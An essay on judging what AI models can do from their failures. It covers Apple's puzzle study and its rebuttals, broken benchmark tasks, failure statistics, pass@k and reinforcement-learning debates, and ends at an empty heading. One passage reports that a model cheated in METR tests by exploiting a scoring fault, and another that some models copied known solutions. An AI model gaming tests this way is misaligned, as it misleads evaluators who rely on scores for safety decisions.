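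| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks |

The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" on. Shojaee and colleagues also tested Claude with thinking off, and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary counterpart of R1. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole answer.

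On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored about zero.

Two further results surprised Shojaee and colleagues. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, then shorter ones near the point where accuracy collapsed, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Accuracy also collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle, even though following a method should take less work than finding one.

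The errors were also uneven. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It handled the 31 moves of a five-disk tower almost perfectly, but in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it went wrong at about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing because it is rarer on the web.

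Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* concluded that reasoning models fail to develop a general ability to solve planning problems, and that current methods may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some readers went further, including the founder of a company that sells AI-written posts. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes him as saying that Apple had just proved that such models "don't actually reason at all".

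### Six pairs and a boat for three

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a rebuttal that appeared the same month, blamed the collapse on the design of the experiments. Its first author, "C. Opus", was Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic language model, and its second was Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Many people took the rebuttal for serious research, but The Decoder reported that Lawsen later explained it was a joke full of errors. In a passage reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Lawsen says he intended "obvious satire" and found that readers couldn't tell it from papers submitted in earnest. Marcus used the admission to dismiss the rebuttal altogether in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

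That was too quick, because one of the objections is right regardless of who made it. Shojaee and colleagues included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and these puzzles have no solution.

Six pairs can never cross in a boat for three. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with his or her own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The boat has room for only one complete pair, so while there are agents on both banks, the far side gains one pair with each trip over and loses one with each trip back. The first boat to carry agents over can take at most three, and the trip back leaves at most two pairs on the far side. That number therefore never exceeds two after a trip back. A single trip must eventually take all the agents still on the near side, and it too can carry at most three, so no more than five pairs can cross. A boat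 for four is enough, because it can take two pairs over and bring one back.

A computer could have found the problem even without a proof. There are only 8,192 ways to place twelve people and a boat on two banks, so a program can search them all almost instantly.

Opus and Lawsen add that the models scored zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were unsolvable. They quote no model that did so, and such an answer may never have been scored, because Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers that gave a list of moves in the requested format. But a model could not have passed whether it said the puzzle was impossible or listed moves anyway.

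In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem. This understates the fault, because the puzzles they dropped were impossible to solve. Their main reply is that the models mostly failed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves with a boat for two. This is a good defense of the narrower finding. They also print part of a chain of thought in which Claude makes a mistake on a valid puzzle with only two pairs. It sends both actors across together and then wrongly concludes that it has broken a rule, even though both agents are still on the other bank.

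### Was there room for the answer?

The comment's other main objection concerns the Tower of Hanoi. A long list of moves may exceed the number of tokens a model can write, in which case the model fails however well it understands the puzzle. Opus and Lawsen assumed that a model has to write out the full sequence again at every step, at about five tokens a move, so that a tower of n disks requires about

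5 × (2^n − 1)²

tokens. From this they calculated that a model with 64,000 tokens could manage seven or eight disks at most, which is suspiciously close to where accuracy collapsed.

The calculation is wrong even on its own assumptions. By this formula, seven disks would take about 81,000 tokens, so the limit should have been six disks. Yet DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18% of its runs. The formula overestimates the tokens needed because the answer has to contain the list of moves only once. At ten tokens a move, twice the comment's figure, the list takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for twelve. It first becomes too long at thirteen disks, where it takes about 82,000.

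The prompt told models to include complete lists of moves while they were thinking, which leaves little room at twelve disks, where two copies of the list would exceed the token budget. But a model could write out the eight-disk solution 25 times and still have tokens to spare. A shortage of tokens can therefore explain failures on the tallest towers, but not the collapse at eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed everything above twelve disks.

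The position of the first mistake also supports them. With eight disks, the models typically went wrong around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 out of 1,023, long before they ran out of tokens. Random token selection wasn't the main cause either. When the team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, it collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with random sampling. Even at temperature 0, though, a long answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

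Some models stopped on purpose. Opus and Lawsen quote an answer, from a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. A tester who marks this as a failure is right that the model didn't do what the prompt asked, but has no evidence that it couldn't.

### A program instead of a list

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. They report very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but they give no accuracy figures and admit that they ran too few trials for a proper statistical sample. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, independently made the same point. According to The Decoder, he observed that a model may struggle to list the more than 32,000 moves for fifteen disks but can instantly write a program that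 produces them. He asked why we should judge a language model on its own when ordinary chatbots come with a tool for running code.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, not obtain solutions, which they already had. They compare the objection to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand when software can do it. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

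The reply is fair, since a model can write a famous program from memory without being able to carry out its steps. But it also narrows what the experiment can show. Many programmers who could write that program in a minute would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves done by hand, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle or couldn't reason. The Tower of Hanoi results show that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure without tools, which is a real limitation but a much narrower one than a general failure of reasoning.

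The experiment with supplied methods was meant to close this gap by showing that models can't even follow instructions. But the models very likely already knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi, so including it in the prompt gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this as a possible explanation and repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. Supplying the method made no difference there either. However, that method is a search in which the solver tries the possible moves in turn and backs up after a dead end. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the test doesn't separate finding a solution from carrying one out.

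Chan also reads the shorter chains of thought as good judgement, arguing that the models recognise that thousands of error-prone steps aren't worth attempting and look for an alternative. Shojaee and colleagues read them as a fundamental limit on how models use extra computation. Token counts are consistent with both explanations. Chan's is less persuasive for the smaller puzzles, where a complete answer would have been short.

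### The same puzzles, repaired

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials for each setting. To test whether the length of the answer caused the failures in the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. They tried three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from around eight.

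They also had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. This did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The pair made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. Unlike in the other set-up, the number of tokens stayed high on the puzzles the pair couldn't solve, so the fall in effort near the collapse doesn't happen in every set-up.

These results are further evidence against the idea that models failed only because they ran out of room. But they don't show that the task was otherwise the same. A model that starts from the middle has to work out how far the solution has progressed before it can choose the next move, and an error in any stage still makes the whole attempt fail.

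The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, with up to 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four people. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with the four-person boat. It had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for their three-pair puzzle. It struggled most when four and especially five pairs had to cross with the three-person boat.

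The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the model can take two pairs over, bring one back and repeat this until everyone has crossed, which takes 197 crossings. Five pairs is the most that a boat for three can take across, according to the proof above, so that puzzle leaves hardly any room for error. (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain at one point why puzzles with more than five pairs and this boat are easier, but by their own rule those puzzles can't be solved.) Still, writing out 197 correct crossings shows that length alone doesn't make the model fail. And since Gemini could manage the boat for two, the early collapse in Apple's experiment probably reflects the models Apple tested, not reasoning models in general.

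Almost all the results about particular models under stated conditions therefore still hold. The models in Apple's study could not reliably write out the Tower of Hanoi moves for more than about eight disks, and most of them failed on a three-pair River Crossing puzzle that has a solution. Their failures with six or more pairs are not evidence of inability, because those puzzles have no solution. The conclusion about fundamental barriers needed more evidence, since it covers puzzles, prompts and models that nobody had tried. All the models in the dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so even the results that hold are little evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

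### Tests that reject correct programs

Some of the most widely used benchmarks contain many faulty items. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix faults in real software. Each task comes from a public report of a problem in one of twelve programming projects. The model gets the report and the program from before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests, which the project's programmers wrote for their own repair, then check whether the change works. OpenAI knew that some of these tasks were unfair, so in 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

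By early 2026, the best score on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

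In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task was to make a program take account of a certain kind of annotation when drawing diagrams. The hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", the name the original programmer had chosen. A model that solved the problem but gave the function another name failed before the tests had started. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For instance, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function together, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

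The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be passed, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, barely more than the best model had already scored.

### Why faults collect among the failures

It is no accident that an audit of failed tasks finds so many faulty ones. A sound task leaves the list of failures as soon as some model solves it. An impossible task stays there for good. Suppose a fraction f of the tasks in a benchmark are impossible, and every model fails a fraction s of the sound ones. Among the tasks that every model fails, the share of impossible ones is then

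f / (f + (1 − f) × s).

In an invented example, 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible. If weak models all fail the same half of the sound tasks, impossible tasks make up only about 10% of the tasks that every model fails. That share rises to 51% when improved models all fail the same 5% of the sound tasks, and to 84% when they all fail the same 1%. As models improve, the remaining failures on the same benchmark become much weaker evidence that models lack an ability.

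In a mature benchmark, the tasks that no model has solved are the least reliable evidence of what models can't do. Before treating one as evidence, a tester should have someone solve it from the description alone and then run that solution through the scoring program. For River Crossing, a few lines of code would have been enough to do this check.

Faulty tasks don't always lead to failure, though, because models may have seen the solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled the setting's name in its chain of thought from the release notes for a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce either the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. So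 a high score on such a benchmark is also poor evidence of ability.

### A replacement with the same problem

In that audit OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents investigated these under human supervision and confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five software engineers per task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

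If about 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model fails only about 20%, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some faults make a task easy to pass. OpenAI found tests that accepted incomplete repairs, and the engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. So we can't correct a score for faulty tasks by adding the faulty share back on.

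OpenAI has an interest in these findings, because its own models take both tests and it looks better if the tasks they fail turn out to be broken. It also chose the 138 tasks in the first audit based on what its own model got wrong. But OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified itself, and its report of remembered solutions casts doubt on its own high scores as well as its competitors'. It also published several flawed tasks in enough detail for any programmer to check, so the existence of flaws is hard to doubt. The exact percentages depend on judgements about what a programmer could reasonably infer from a description, and an estimate from someone whose models aren't competing would be useful.

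The company also has a reason to want accurate scores. It uses them to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and a broken test could make a dangerous ability look absent.

### Errors in the answer key

Even mathematics tests, where an answer is either right or wrong, can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, with support from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of these flags were probably valid. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Of the 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru.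 Tier 4, the most difficult group, was no worse than the rest, with 19 of its 50 problems affected.

In an earlier analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. After subtracting these, it concluded that 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for the models of the time. This reasoning was sensible, and more careful than most claims about what models can't do, but the assumed error rate was far too low. If Epoch had subtracted a third of the problems instead of a tenth, it would have had no grounds to call any of them out of reach.

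Epoch AI wrote in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrected version of FrontierMath "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". For models that Epoch had already tested, only the scores increased, since correcting an answer key doesn't change a model's mathematical ability. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. This is what one would expect if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score by a similar amount. The old scores therefore ranked the models reasonably well but underestimated how much mathematics they could do.

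## What error rates can and cannot establish

Even on a sound test with a correct answer key, a model usually gets some questions wrong. In ordinary software, one wrong output is a bug because the program is supposed to obey fixed rules. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) explain that a machine-learning model generalises from examples and that its developers expect occasional mistakes. One mistake therefore doesn't settle whether the model has a capability, and Yang and colleagues use the failure rate to measure how far it has one. A failure rate is much better evidence than a single transcript, but people can read too much into it, especially when it is 100%.

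### Twenty failures in a row

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will therefore fail all 20 attempts 82% of the time, so 20 failures hardly distinguish it from a model that never succeeds.

They do make a high success rate implausible. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

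p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, though it is poor for very short runs.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The first row applies to Bender and Koller, who inferred from five continuations that GPT-2 couldn't add three and five. Even if all five continuations were fair attempts, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

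If p were above the bound, a run of failures this long would occur less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, because that probability also depends on what else the tester knows about the model. No number of failures brings the bound to zero, but for many purposes it doesn't have to be zero. A firm that wants a model to do its accounts has no reason to care whether the model never succeeds or succeeds once in 300 attempts.

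### What counts as an attempt

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, and repeated runs of a model often aren't. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of how people were testing that model, describes the extreme case, in which GPT-3 runs at temperature 0 and gives the same wrong answer to a prompt every time. Three hundred such runs amount to one attempt, and the upper bound after one failure is 95%. The commenter adds that the model might answer the same question correctly nearly every time if the tester sampled at random and kept the best-ranked of several answers.

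Less extreme cases are common. Suppose a tester runs a model 15 times on each of 20 sums and it fails all 300 times. If the model's success depends mostly on which sum it gets, the tester has learned little more from 300 runs than from 20. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of attempts,

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of runs per sum and r is the correlation between two runs on the same sum. With r at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 38 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 8%. Unfortunately, a tester who has seen nothing but failures can't estimate r from them, because the results don't vary. It has to come from other tests, or the tester has to use more sums and fewer runs of each.

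An average over varied questions can also hide where the failures are. Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car and whose training data included no one in a wheelchair. If wheelchair users appear in 1% of the test pictures and the program misses every one, its error rate rises by one percentage point. Someone who looked only at the overall error rate would call the program reliable, although it lacks an important ability.

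Yang and colleagues tested whether a finer breakdown is useful. They trained 100 versions of a model to judge whether a product review was favourable. All the versions were about equally accurate on reviews of home and kitchen goods, but they differed in accuracy on ten other kinds of review. Separate scores for sentences with negations, comparisons and similar features improved predictions of those differences for five of the ten kinds. Scores on random subsets of the same size gave no similar improvement. The experiment was exploratory and used a much simpler type of model than today's chatbots, but the advice to report failures by type applies to both.

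### One success in a hundred, or a hundred steps in a row

The choice of what to count as a success can turn a poor result into an excellent one. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem on which each independent attempt has the chance p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 5%, the model fails 19 times out of 20, but its pass@100 is 99.4%.

Testers usually estimate pass@k by drawing more samples than they need. If they draw n and find c correct, the standard formula, which Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, is

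pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Pass@k can distinguish models that an ordinary error rate can't. If one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark on any attempt, and another always solves the same 5% of the problems and never the rest, both have an error rate of 95%. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model solves nearly the whole benchmark, while the second still solves 5% of it. Only the second model has anything like a fixed set of problems it can't do.

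Long tasks have the opposite effect, because the model has to get every step right. If each of T steps succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects errors, the chance of a perfect result is p^T. Opus and Lawsen used this formula in the dispute over Apple's puzzles. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a model has a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake, and at 99.9% the chance is below 0.005%. The model with 99.99% accuracy would therefore fail most of the time if a tester graded whole answers, but would look almost perfect if the tester graded individual tokens.

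Some researchers have presented this compounding as a fundamental limit on language models. Opus and Lawsen object that this view assumes a model can't recognise and adapt to its own limitations, but their evidence is weak. They point to a model that cut its list of moves short to save space, which doesn't show that it could recognise a wrong move. Still, error correction makes a large difference when it happens. If a model with 99.99% accuracy per token finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.001%, and its chance of getting all 10,000 tokens right rises from 37% to 90%. The formula assumes that errors stay uncorrected, which a tester can check by looking at whether the model ever recovers from one.

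### Fifty per cent or eighty per cent

METR, which tests AI systems, summarises a model's results with a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds a given share of the time. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Whether the model counts as able to do two-hour tasks therefore depends on the threshold.

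The gap between the two numbers is wider than a constant error rate would produce. If the model had the same small chance of making a fatal error in every minute's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, since 0.5^(93/289) is about 0.8. METR's 80% figure is less than a third of that. One plausible reason is that tasks of equal length differ in other ways, and the model nearly always completes some half-hour tasks and nearly always fails at others. If so, its errors are not all slips that anyone would eventually make on a long task, and some may reflect abilities it lacks.

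The threshold matters even more for people who need near-perfect work. METR's method fits a curve in which the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time the length of the task doubles. A curve through the two points for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is too far from the two points to be trusted, and the model obviously does many longer tasks reliably. But the calculation shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what a user could safely leave unchecked.

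METR gave three values for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. Each way of scoring such a run has some justification. It can count as a failure, because the model didn't do what the tester asked, or as a success, because it met the literal terms of the test. It can also be discarded as not an attempt at the task, as Harding and Sharadin's protocol would require. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 50 of 100 runs, cheats in 20 and fails in the other 30. Its success rate is then 50%, 70% or 62.5%, depending on the scoring. The third figure is the best guide to what the model can do when it tries, as long as the tester also reports the 20 discarded runs. The 50% figure is the right one for someone who has to rely on the model.

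### Does rare success count as an ability?

If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, it looks false to say that the model can't solve it, but it also seems odd to say simply that it can. In 2025 this became a practical question about how developers train reasoning models. They start from a base model, which has learned to predict text, and apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program marks the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Scores rise, often by a lot, but researchers disagree about whether the training teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

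Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

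Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of its k samples is correct. By that standard, the base models already had the abilities, and the training narrowed those abilities. A tester who gave a base model only one try per problem would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve the harder problems, and later that the training had taught it to.

A high pass@k may reflect luck. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. On some of their tests, luck needs far fewer attempts. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would give a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Pass@k therefore needs a chance baseline for the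 same k, and that baseline can be surprisingly high for short answers. It is close to zero when the answer is a program that has to pass a set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on those tasks.

They also read the models' reasoning on the GSM8K school mathematics problems that each model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Twenty-five problems met this condition for the base model, and it had produced at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. The same was true of five out of six problems from the 2024 AIME, after they set aside one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but they make it hard to dismiss the base models' rare successes as guesses.

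Wen and colleagues reply that pass@k gives credit for right answers that follow from wrong or incomplete reasoning. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. Another language model judged each chain of thought several times. On this measure, a trained model scored higher than its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which the base model couldn't have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

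The result didn't extend to every benchmark. On two easier sets, the base model could already solve the problems within a few tries, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues compared only one main pair of models, and the judge was a fairly small model whose verdicts sometimes conflicted. But their criticism of pass@k is right, and Yue and colleagues partly anticipated it by checking the reasoning themselves. Researchers still dispute how often the base models' rare successes come from sound reasoning, which seems to depend on the problems.

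The latest contribution, by Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, starts from the problems that a model never solves. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this type compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If r_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the attempt's weight in the training is roughly

(r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

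When every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so each attempt gets zero weight and the training has nothing to reinforce. Cai and colleagues therefore had a teacher supply worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could do, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

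Cai and colleagues describe this as moving the boundary of a model's reasoning capacity, though they call pass@256 only an empirical proxy for that boundary. The caution is necessary because a problem can cross the measured boundary even if the model could sometimes solve it before training. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If training raises the rate to 2%, the model will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the gain may come from problems where the success rate really was zero, but a count of solved and unsolved problems can't distinguish these from problems where the rate was only low.

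Earlier evidence also suggests a gradual scale. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied how the share of problems a model solves grows with the number of attempts. With attempts plotted on a logarithmic scale, the curves for models in the same family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. If one model needs ten times as many attempts to go from solving 40% of the problems to solving 60%, a weaker model in the same family also needs roughly ten times as many, although it takes more attempts to reach 40%. The fitted curves were inexact, especially on one set of formal proofs. Where they hold, a model that "can" differs from one that "can't" largely in how many attempts it needs.

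Rare success should count as some evidence of ability when it clearly beats the chance baseline and the method is sound. Counting the successes is better than checking only whether there was one. On an AIME problem, someone guessing evenly among the 1,000 possible answers will more often than not get at least one right in 1,024 tries, but has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten or more. A model with ten right answers has therefore done something other than guess evenly, even though it failed 99% of the time.

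A model that rarely succeeds at a task is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 100 times and keep the version that passes, so a 5% success rate may be enough. But someone who asks for medical advice 100 times and gets five good answers can't pick them out. Even a very low success rate matters for harmful abilities, because an attacker with unlimited tries needs only one success.

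### When every attempt shares the same obstacle

The argument so far assumes that the set-up gives the model a fair chance, but a bad prompt or some other auxiliary factor could mask the ability. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

A tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability. If it does, it succeeds in 90% of attempts. If it doesn't, it always fails. The model fails once. This had a 10% chance of happening if the model has the ability and a 100% chance if it lacks it, so the probability that it has the ability drops to

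0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 9%.

On these assumptions a single failure is powerful evidence, which is why the argument from failure can seem so convincing. Now add a 40% chance that the set-up masks the ability completely. A model with the ability then fails either because of the mask or, when there is no mask, by an ordinary slip. The chance of a failure is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the probability that the model has the ability is

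0.46 / (0.46 + 1) = 32%.

Ten failures in the same set-up make ordinary slips an implausible explanation, since ten in a row would have a chance of one in ten billion. But the mask would produce ten failures as easily as one. The chance of ten failures given the ability is therefore still almost exactly 0.4, and the probability that the model has the ability falls only to 29%, where it would stay even after a thousand failures.

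Changing the set-up works much better. Suppose the model fails ten times in each of three set-ups, and whether one set-up masks the ability is independent of whether the others do. If the model has the ability, all three set-ups must be masking it. The chance of that is 0.4³ = 0.064, so the probability that the model has the ability drops to 6%. With six such set-ups, it would drop to 0.4%.

| Failures | Probability that the model has the ability |
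|---|---|
| 1, with no chance of a mask | 9% |
| 1 in one set-up that may mask it | 32% |
| 10 in that set-up | 29% |
| 1 in each of three set-ups | 9% |
| 10 in each of three set-ups | 6% |

The main weakness of a low score with a narrow margin of error is that the margin doesn't cover the possibility that the test hides an ability the model has. The margin describes only how much the score would vary if the tester repeated the same test, and a large sample can make it tiny. A tester therefore learns far more about whether the model has the ability from three attempts in three different set-ups than from a thousand in one.

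The three set-ups have to differ in the obstacles they present. Three wordings of a question all pass through the same tokenizer, so if the tokenizer is the problem, all three will fail. Suppose half of the 40% comes from an obstacle common to all the set-ups, and the rest from independent obstacles in each. Ten failures in each of the three set-ups then leave an 18% probability that the model has the ability, three times the figure if all the obstacles were independent. If the common obstacle were the only one, the probability would be 29%, and the second and third set-ups would add no evidence.

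People who start with different opinions can also reasonably keep disagreeing after seeing the same failures. Someone who was 90% sure of the ability, perhaps because the model does well at closely related tasks, should still be 78% sure after ten failures in one set-up. After ten failures in each of three independent set-ups, that person should be 37% sure, and someone who started at 50% should be 6% sure. Bringing them to agree takes failures in more set-ups rather than more repetitions in the same ones.

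### Gwern's maxim

In July 2020, many people were posting GPT-3's mistakes online as proof of what it couldn't do. Gwern, a writer who had experimented with the model for weeks, replied that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (quoted in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, a 2020 MetaFilter discussion). He added that the prompt and sampling settings mattered a lot, and that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed him, he had eventually found a combination that worked. A blog post from the same month, *GPT-3* (2020), goes further, claiming that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

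The second half of the maxim is correct if "prove" means logical proof. The probability that the model has the ability never reaches zero as long as there is some chance that every set-up so far has masked it. But failures are still evidence, although people sometimes cite the maxim as if they were not. In the example above, varied failures lowered the probability from 50% to 6%, and courts and doctors act on weaker evidence than that.

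If a better prompt fixed most of GPT-3's failures, as Gwern's experience suggests, 40% is too low for the chance of a mask. At 80%, ten failures in each of three independent set-ups would still leave a 34% chance that the model has the ability, and it would take ten set-ups to bring that down to about 10%. But Gwern gave no count of his failures, and a figure for GPT-3, which only continued text, may be too high for a chatbot trained to follow instructions. As models get better at understanding prompts, a smaller share of their failures will come from the prompt, so failure will be stronger evidence that they lack the ability.

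The first half of the maxim needs more qualification than it usually gets, because a success proves an ability only if nothing else is likely to have produced it. The discussion in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* lists several ways users fooled themselves. Random sampling was on by default, so they could keep trying until they got a good answer. They could also trim the text or undo a bad turn. They shared only the interesting transcripts, and other people passed on the most striking of those. One commenter replies that such selection can make an answer that comes up once in 100 tries look normal, but that a bad prompt can understate a model's ability by far more, and that critics like sharing bad samples even more than other people like sharing good ones.

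Another commenter raises the possibility that GPT-3 had memorised the sums of short numbers. If so, its correct answers show that it knew those sums, which may be all that "knowledge" means in the maxim, but not that it could add. Testing whether it could add requires numbers too long for their sums to have been memorised. It also helps to look at how the wrong answers differ from the right ones, as the commenter suggests.

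Successes and failures are therefore more alike than the maxim implies. Inferring an ability from a success requires ruling out luck, selection and memory, and inferring its absence from a failure requires ruling out the masks that could hide it. The real difference is practical, because a few dozen new questions will usually rule out luck, but no comparably short procedure rules out every mask. A third commenter proposes a modest improvement, which is to reword each prompt several times before drawing any conclusion from it.

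### A trial with no significant difference

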